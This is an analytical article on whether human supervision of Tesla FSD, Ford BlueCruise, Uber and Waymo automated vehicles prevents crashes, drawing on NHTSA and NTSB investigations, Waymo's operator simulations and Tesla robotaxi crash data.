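The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, reviewed Tesla's statistics, carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and approved FSD for use in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (2026) concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver strictly. That is a low standard if nobody has shown that the other systems prevent crashes. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, has formally asked RDW for the evidence behind this statement, according to the council's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*.

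RDW also reports that Dutch owners drove about 24 million km in FSD-equipped cars after the approval without any "relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas in North America would have about seven major collisions over that distance. Having no major collisions would be encouraging, but RDW doesn't explain which incidents it considers relevant, and European roads are safer than North American ones.

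In Australia, the insurer Zurich offers cheaper premiums to people who use FSD. If careful drivers are more likely to use FSD, its users would make fewer claims, and the discount would make business sense even if FSD prevented no crashes. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* (2026) nevertheless treats the discount as confirmation that FSD reduces crashes.

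### A fairer test

Senator Markey's office wants NHTSA to require companies to disclose miles driven, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any safety claims they make publicly. Outsiders could then compare FSD and manual driving on the same kind of road in the same weather, but there would still be differences between the people who use FSD and those who don't.

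A randomized trial would test whether access to Tesla's FSD reduces crashes. Tesla could give free access to a random half of the owners who have not bought FSD, then count every major collision in both halves, whether or not the system was on. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would then be part of the measured effect instead of a source of bias. To have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent difference in total collisions, each half would need to drive about 3 billion miles. Tesla says its US fleet drives more than 30 billion miles a year, so a fraction of its owners could drive enough miles in about a year.

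For now, the evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes is much stronger than the evidence that supervising a Level 2 system does. Emergency braking has roughly halved rear-end crashes across many carmakers' vehicles, in studies that don't depend on one company's account of its own product. Level 2 may add to that benefit, as Tesla's figures suggest, or reduce it. Cicchino therefore recommends that emergency braking and lane departure prevention stay on whenever a Level 2 system is driving.

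## What do crash investigations show about supervising drivers?

Investigators can often find out what drivers were doing just before a crash, which can't be learned from crash rates. Most new cars record speed, braking and steering in the last seconds before an impact, and some also record where the driver was looking.

### 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA examined such records when it investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It closed the investigation, EA22002, in April 2024. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at or before the crash. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the full breakdown.

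| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to the inquiry | 81 | 7 |
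| Test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. In the 211 frontal crashes, neither Autopilot nor the driver dealt with the hazard in time, so they count toward the *f* × *m* term in the formula for the supervised crash rate. The closing summary describes all 211 as giving an attentive driver enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but investigators had the data to measure that time in only 109. The last column of the next table is calculated for a car that has to stop from 110 km/h, braking at 7 m/s² as in the earlier examples.

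| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 7.8 seconds or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.8 to 7.8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | None to 2.8 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | None |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes (54 percent). At 110 km/h, five seconds would have been just enough for a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds to stop. In many of the other 50 crashes, even an attentive driver might only have been able to swerve or reduce the speed of the impact. It is therefore fair to call about half of the measured crashes avoidable, but doubtful whether the rest were.

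Investigators could also see how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered that late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not engaged enough in driving, even though they had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. But the record of pedal and steering movements can be the same whether a driver was reading a text message or watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake, as some of the Volvo drivers did on the test track.

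### Crashes that began with the driver's own action

In 111 crashes, the driver accidentally overrode Autopilot's automatic steering by turning the wheel hard enough to switch it off, while the cruise control kept the car moving at the same speed. A driver who didn't notice would assume that the car was still steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the override.

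If Autopilot would otherwise have stayed in its lane, these crashes count toward *w*, the crashes that supervisors cause. They make up 24 percent of the 467 crashes, which suggests that *w* was not negligible for Autopilot. Much of the problem came from Autopilot's design. In the other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested, the automatic steering paused when the driver turned the wheel and then resumed by itself.

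In the 145 crashes on slippery roads, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so a driver watching the road could have done little by then. The driver's mistake was using Autopilot in conditions where Tesla advised against it. Supervising a Level 2 system includes deciding when to turn it on, and a camera that monitors the driver's eyes can't detect a poor decision.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and make it clearer to drivers which functions were on. When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened another inquiry to check whether the recall had worked.

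### Glare and fog

A newer investigation concerns FSD, which relies on cameras alone. It is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or air that was hard to see through. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the impaired view or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

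In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same type of investigation that preceded the Autopilot recall. It covers 3.2 million cars, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. Some of these incidents led to crashes.

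Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera images that it says eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

These crashes fit the concern that a person and a machine may fail in the same conditions. The driver has the one advantage of knowing that it is foggy and that fog makes driving harder. But drivers can't see the camera's picture, so they may not realize that FSD no longer detects a car they can still faintly see through the windshield. Nine crashes are too few to show how often drivers fail to compensate, especially since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

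### The last 30 seconds in San Antonio

The NTSB investigated far fewer crashes than NHTSA but reconstructed them in much more detail. Its 2026 report covers the San Antonio crash described earlier and one in Philadelphia eight days later. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise.

In San Antonio, the car chimed and displayed a message telling the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. Each time, he had been looking away for at least five seconds. The second alert came early enough to prevent the crash. At 74.7 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² has to start braking about 2.4 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle, so he had 5.6 seconds to see the Honda, realize it was stationary and start braking. But the alert did not warn him that a car was stopped ahead, and three seconds later he was looking at the console again.

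| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

These figures come from NTSB's analysis and add up to one second of looking at the road, but elsewhere in the same report NTSB puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. Either way, he had almost no chance to recognize the danger. During the first look, the Honda's image would have grown by only about an eighth, and after that look he had to start braking within 0.8 seconds to stop in time. By the second look, it was too late to stop, although he could still have slowed down or swerved.

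He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The car's driver monitoring system also rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

### How a glance reset the timer

Ford's system defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. The count restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking ahead, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look at the console for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96 percent of the time, without getting an alert. At the San Antonio driver's speed, the car would travel 160 meters between glances at the road.

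The danger came from the driver looking away again before he had taken in what was ahead, and a shorter limit on single glances would not have solved this. None of his last three looks at the console exceeded two seconds, the maximum in NHTSA's recommendations for designing in-car screens. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and it has asked Ford to make the system respond to repeated short glances.

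The Philadelphia crash investigation also showed that the monitoring system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. The system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classified him as looking through the windshield every time.

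Phone records show that the driver was not calling or texting when she crashed, but investigators never had access to the phone, so she may have been using an app. They did establish that someone reading a phone in that position would have received no alert.

### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford traveling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The collision killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

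The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. She was driving through a work zone with a 45 mph limit and told police she had been going no faster than 64 mph.

The speed mattered because the road curved and rose, so she could have seen the Elantra from only about 160 meters away.

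| Speed | Time in view | Time needed to brake | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 45 mph | 7.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The braking times again assume 7 m/s². Driving at the speed limit would have more than doubled the time she had to react. Her actual view may have been shorter, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment.

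BlueCruise allowed her to choose that speed. The car had an optional feature that adjusts cruise control to the posted limit, but it was evidently off, since it would have held the car to 65 mph, the 45 mph limit plus a 20 mph margin that Ford let drivers select. The NTSB listed Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as a contributing cause.

The crash is weak evidence that automation made the driver inattentive, because drunk drivers also hit stopped cars while driving manually. About three in ten US traffic deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment. NTSB blamed alcohol, probable phone use and overreliance on BlueCruise, but it didn't interview the driver or learn how familiar she was with the system. It inferred overreliance from how she seemed to be using the phone and from an earlier alert for looking away. The San Antonio crash is better evidence,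 because the Ford's driver knew the system well and police found no sign that he was intoxicated. Alcohol may still have contributed to that crash, because the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which could explain why the Honda had stopped in the middle of a highway.

### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, to avoid braking for misread signs and bridges. The cutoff depends on speed because a faster car has to start braking farther from an obstacle, and the sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range. A car slowing gently from 75 mph, at 3 m/s², has to start braking nearly 190 meters away. Both Fords were traveling faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control would not have responded to the stopped cars even if the sensors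 had detected them clearly.

That left automatic emergency braking, which acts only when the camera and radar together give a confidence of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, that there is a hazard. The Philadelphia car first detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond. The corresponding unit in the San Antonio car recorded nothing. Ford suggested it had lost power, though the car's hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived.

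The same conditions made the drivers less likely to expect a hazard and the cars less likely to respond to one. On a nearly empty highway at night, people can drive fast and have little reason to expect a stopped car. Both Fords were traveling above the cruise control's cutoff speed, and speed and darkness together made emergency braking less reliable.

Ford told NTSB that its approach to false detections is consistent with the rest of the industry. NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, and it credited Ford with tracking drivers' eyes and restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways. But a carmaker that knows its car can't respond to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph has more reason to make sure that the driver is able to, so the technology's limits don't excuse a monitoring system that a 0.2-second glance can reset.

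Better protective automation might have saved the Honda's driver even if the Ford's driver had done nothing. A US rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and at least activates at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph that started braking hard 146 feet (45 meters) from the obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

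### A driver who overrode the system

In the two Ford crashes, the driver should have intervened but did not. A 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, near Houston, involved the opposite error. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on July 15, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street on the evening of June 19 and crashed into a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died.

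The driver had told police that FSD was on. The car's data showed that he had overridden it "by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%", according to the report, as quoted by the local news site Covering Katy. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

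Nobody has established why he pressed the pedal. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he said he had turned on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Authorities found no alcohol in his system, and he never braked in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the woman's family is suing both him and Tesla. The findings are preliminary. Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* gives a timeline of 12 to 24 months, which puts NTSB's final report in mid-2027 at the earliest.

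If FSD would have continued safely down the street without the driver's input, the crash counts toward *w*, and the car would have been safer if nobody had been able to press the accelerator. The automation did no obvious harm compared with manual driving, though, because flooring the accelerator in an ordinary car has the same effect. It would have done harm if the driver stopped paying attention because FSD was on, but the preliminary findings don't show whether he did.

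Protective automation might have prevented this crash. Automatic train protection would have braked a speeding train, but in this Tesla, pressing the accelerator all the way down overrode FSD. Drivers should be able to override a Level 2 system because they are supposed to correct its mistakes, but they can then also override it when it is working properly.

The crash also shows that a failure can be hard to classify. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, the driver overrode FSD seconds before the crash. If the override came less than five seconds before, Tesla's counting rule would attribute the crash to FSD, even though the driver had taken control of the speed.

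### The hazards that drivers caught

In the Autopilot investigation, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 54 percent of the crashes. That figure doesn't measure how often drivers miss such hazards, which could be much less than half the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers met 20,000 hazards that were visible for at least five seconds and 500 that were visible for less. If they crashed into 59 of the first group and 50 of the second, as in NHTSA's data, they missed 0.3 percent of the hazards with a long view and 10 percent of those with a short one. Most of the crashes would still involve a hazard that had been visible for at least five seconds, because drivers met far more of those hazards.

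The investigation also has no comparable figures for Teslas driven manually. Manual drivers sometimes hit vehicles that were in plain view too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how many of the 211 frontal crashes would have happened with manual driving.

Even the crashes are an incomplete sample. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB asked about it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so the gap reflects differences in how companies learn of crashes more than differences in how well drivers supervise. Tesla also misses crashes, because its cars mostly report those that set off airbags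 or similar devices, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag.

Some evidence about successful interventions may already exist. The monitoring unit in the Fords saves its record of the driver's gaze after a crash and when the driver brakes suddenly while BlueCruise is on. If Ford collected those recordings, researchers could compare where drivers looked before catching a hazard and before missing one. The recordings would still leave out drivers who noticed a stopped car early and braked gently.

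## Do trained safety operators and remote staff do better?

A company that tests automated vehicles can study successful interventions because its cars record every takeover. During testing or early service, trained employees called safety operators supervise the car from inside it. Unlike a car owner, a safety operator has an employer who selects them, teaches them what the system gets wrong, pays them to watch the road and can fire them for using a phone.

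### What Waymo's operators prevented

The best direct evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes every contact between the company's cars and anything else around Phoenix, Arizona, during 6.1 million miles with an operator behind the wheel in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel in 2019 and 2020. There were 20 contacts, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and one of the 20 involved a car without an operator. For every takeover, Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operator had left the automation on, and 27 of these simulations ended in contact.

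The simulation starts from the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover and feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving, which gives the path the car would have taken. If that path overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, they might have collided, but the other person might also have reacted. Suppose the car was slowing for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the operator took over and drove on because the pedestrian wasn't going to cross. The driver behind had no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, so replaying that driver's recorded path would produce a rear-end crash that probably wouldn't have happened. In such cases, Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. The simulated driver notices something unexpected and, after a delay, brakes or swerves within human limits.

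There were 19 contacts with operators on board and would have been 46 without them, so the operators prevented 59 percent. Seven of the 46 would have been severe enough to set off an airbag, and the operators prevented five of those or made them milder. In the formula for the supervised crash rate, *f* was about 7.5 contacts per million miles and *m* was 41 percent. But in at least 13 of the 19 contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which an operator can seldom prevent. If we leave those out, *m* was at most 18 percent (6 of 33).

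In one of the more severe cases, a car came the wrong way down a Waymo vehicle's lane late at night, and the operator took over and avoided a collision. In a simulation without the takeover, the software braked to a stop, which is usually the safe response, but the other car still hit the Waymo at 29 mph.

That case also shows how much the results depend on assumptions about how other people would react. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted. In most other cases, it assumed a normal reaction, although a driver looking at a phone might have turned a harmless situation into a crash. The model also produces a single response instead of a range, so each takeover counts as either preventing a contact or not preventing one.

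Small errors in the model could greatly change the estimate of how many contacts the operators prevented. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which means there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If one in a thousand of the apparently harmless ones would really have ended in contact, the operators prevented about twice as many contacts as the simulation estimated. Waymo employees wrote the paper, using a model that outsiders can't inspect.

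In two of the 19 contacts, the operator had already taken over, and in simulation the collision was somewhat worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues describe no contact caused by a takeover, so *w*, the rate of crashes caused by supervisors, appears to have been low. However, their data would presumably leave out any crash that happened well after the operator took control.

Operators prevented a contact about once every 226,000 miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is more than 11,000 hours of driving, or over five years of full-time work. If people are more likely to miss rare events, these operators should have missed many. But they took over for any reason at least once every 226 miles, so they had plenty of practice. Practice also seemed to help the simulator drivers in Nkusi and colleagues' study.

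Waymo chose operators with good driving records and trained them in defensive driving. It restricted their use of handheld devices and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect these operators to avoid collisions better than someone driving an ordinary car, since the operators can give their full attention to watching. They didn't test this. Their paper only compares the operator and automation together with the automation alone.

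### Why disengagement counts mislead

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, but Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, explain that the requirement is too imprecise for companies to report the same kinds of event. They cite an analysis by Song and others that concluded that 68 percent of disengagements happened when a collision was imminent. In Waymo's Arizona data, fewer than 0.1 percent of disengagements led to contact when simulated. Waymo counted every time the automation turned off, for any reason, while California's definition covers only certain safety-relevant cases. So a company's total can depend more on which disengagements it counts than on how well its cars drive.

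The number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the operators are. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier research which found that test drivers started 80 percent of disengagements, either as a precaution or because a maneuver made them uncomfortable. A company could reduce its count by telling operators to wait longer before taking over, but this would make testing more dangerous because they would respond too late to more real failures. Companies also stop reporting disengagements when they move from testing to commercial service, so the record ends when the public starts to depend on the cars.

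### The operator in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including test-track exercises with motorized dummies to prepare for jaywalking pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her overall performance. Yet the NTSB found that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for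 26.5 seconds straight.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
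| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

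The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. That leaves little margin, since people take 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, but Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, ready to intervene.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Emergency braking alone avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked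 perfectly, but a British research center repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. In this situation, an ordinary Volvo with an equally distracted driver would probably have been safer than the test car.

Until the fall of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator and logged unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second employee would have made it harder for the operator to watch television and might have seen the pedestrian.

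The car also had a camera pointed at the operator, but Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. But the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so if complacency was the reason, she had developed it on earlier trips rather than during a long, uneventful drive that night. The crash shows that selection and training can't guarantee attention when nobody checks, but it doesn't show how often trained operators miss hazards.

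### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car whom it calls a safety monitor. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November, or roughly one every 55,000 miles. It compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for US drivers, or one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

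Most of that gap could come from what counts as a crash, since Tesla has to report even minor ones to NHTSA. Electrek's list of the nine crashes includes hitting an animal, backing into something at 6 mph and hitting a fixed object in a parking lot. Many drivers wouldn't report any of these to the police.

| Compared with | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers, police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 times as high |
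| US drivers, minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.1 times as high |
| US drivers, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.6 times as high |
| Waymo, crashes reported to NHTSA | 98,600 | 1.8 times as high |
| San Francisco ride-hail drivers, crashes of any kind | 15,414 | 72 percent lower |

The figure for minor collisions comes from TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* (2026). The last row comes from a study of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which Chen and Shladover criticize for probably counting some crashes twice. San Francisco's streets are also denser than Austin's, so this row is likely biased in Tesla's favor. The first row is biased against Tesla. Nobody has a benchmark for human drivers in Austin that includes every minor collision, so these figures don't show whether Tesla's supervised robotaxis crashed more than people do.

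Waymo's figure is the most comparable because it comes from the same federal reports. But Tesla's rate is based on only nine crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone is large. The underlying rate could be anywhere from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 120,000, a range that includes Waymo's rate. Tesla's mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) puts it at about 700,000 miles through November, which would mean one crash every 78,000 miles.

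Even a crash rate equal to Waymo's would be a poor result for Tesla, because most of Waymo's cars had nobody on board to prevent crashes. How poor it would be depends on how many crashes Tesla's monitors prevented. According to Jacobs, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, Tesla has not released figures on how often its monitors intervene. If they prevented few crashes, they added little safety, but if they prevented half, the automation alone would have crashed about every 28,000 miles.

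The monitors may have had less control than Waymo's operators. They usually sat in the passenger seat with a kill switch, which can stop a car but presumably can't steer it. Stopping would help avoid a parking-lot post, but not a vehicle coming from behind.

### Driving from a distance

Robotaxi companies also employ remote operators. At most companies, they advise the software, for example on how to get past a blocked lane, while the car still drives itself. Cruise's cars in San Francisco needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, according to *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024). Operators who respond only to alerts from the car avoid the dull job of watching for rare errors, but they can't catch failures that the software doesn't detect.

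Tesla's remote operators can also drive the car themselves, and at least two crashes happened while they were doing so. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in July 2025 a safety monitor asked for assistance, and the remote operator sped up, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) reports that in January 2026 another remote operator took control of a stationary car and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

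Both crashes count toward *w* because the person who took over caused them. They are two of the 17 crashes Tesla had reported by mid-May 2026. Each car also had a monitor on board who didn't prevent the collision, perhaps because they assumed the remote operator could see the obstacle.

Remote drivers work from video that arrives late and may be of poor quality, and they can't feel how the car is moving. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 people who had finished a standard training course and were learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas for the company Vay, where Hans works. The trainees drove 14,292 km on public roads, only in daylight and dry weather and on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver in the car corrected their errors 183 times, about once every 78 km. The trainees reacted too late to signs, red lights and other road users,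 or drifted out of their lane. They needed fewer and fewer corrections over their first 400 km, but improved only slightly after that.

The safety drivers had an easier job than someone supervising good automation. They had to step in about every three and a half hours of driving, so errors were not very rare. The remote driver also told them what the car was about to do, and they took over if it did something else. This should help prevent the kind of wrong expectation that led to collisions on the Volvo test track, because a safety driver who hears "stopping at the sign" can tell much sooner that the car isn't stopping. But Hans and Adamy analyzed only the appropriate interventions, so their data don't show how many errors the safety drivers missed or how often they intervened needlessly.

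### Tesla removes its monitors

In January 2026, Tesla began running some robotaxis with no employee on board. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that by September the company had removed onboard monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require them. Remote operators can still take control.

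Tesla also put the Cybercab into service in Austin on September 3. This robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over driving. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

Tesla says its robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without monitors between January 22 and October 18, 2026 (Tesla Mag, *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, 2026). Tesla reports that no airbags went off and that the robotaxis hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It also reports no injuries, but it counts only those from collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. It therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to the hospital.

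Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 airbag crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is fair, the chance of having none at the human crash rate is less than 2 percent. The estimate for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is 0.52, so having none of those is very weak evidence of safer driving.

The same data allow a comparison between unsupervised robotaxis and supervised Teslas. In Tesla's 2025 figures, customers using FSD had 0.38 major collisions per million miles on urban collectors and 0.60 on local streets. At those rates, they would have one or two major collisions in 3.1 million miles on average, with a 15 to 30 percent chance of having none. The robotaxis had none over that distance, so removing the supervisor could have made the cars somewhat safer, somewhat more dangerous, or neither. The comparison is also limited because the customers used older software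 and drove on a wider range of roads.

Minor crashes continued after the change. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, up from 22 in July, with a median speed of 1 mph. Tesla hasn't said how many miles it drove with monitors in that period, so nobody can calculate separate crash rates for driving with and without them.

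One Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and off a curb at up to 3 mph. A person with a brake pedal might have stopped it. But another Cybercab had a human monitor on board when it drove into a large flooded pothole.

### Waymo without operators

Waymo has driven much farther without operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own latest figures, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), cover 220 million miles and show 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

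Many of the human drivers in these benchmarks have older cars without emergency braking. An insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles therefore added a second benchmark of recent cars with modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the recent cars. Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage, and its automation without an on-board supervisor appears to be considerably safer than a person driving with modern driver assistance.

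These results compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision, so they don't show how much a supervisor would add. But if Waymo now has 6 percent as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would, even a perfect supervisor could prevent only those crashes, and some of them will be impossible for anyone in the car to prevent. A supervisor who occasionally caused a serious crash could cancel out the benefit of preventing the others.

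A supervisor might still prevent many less serious crashes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had made them drive into chains, gates and other barriers. A person would see most gates in time to avoid hitting them.

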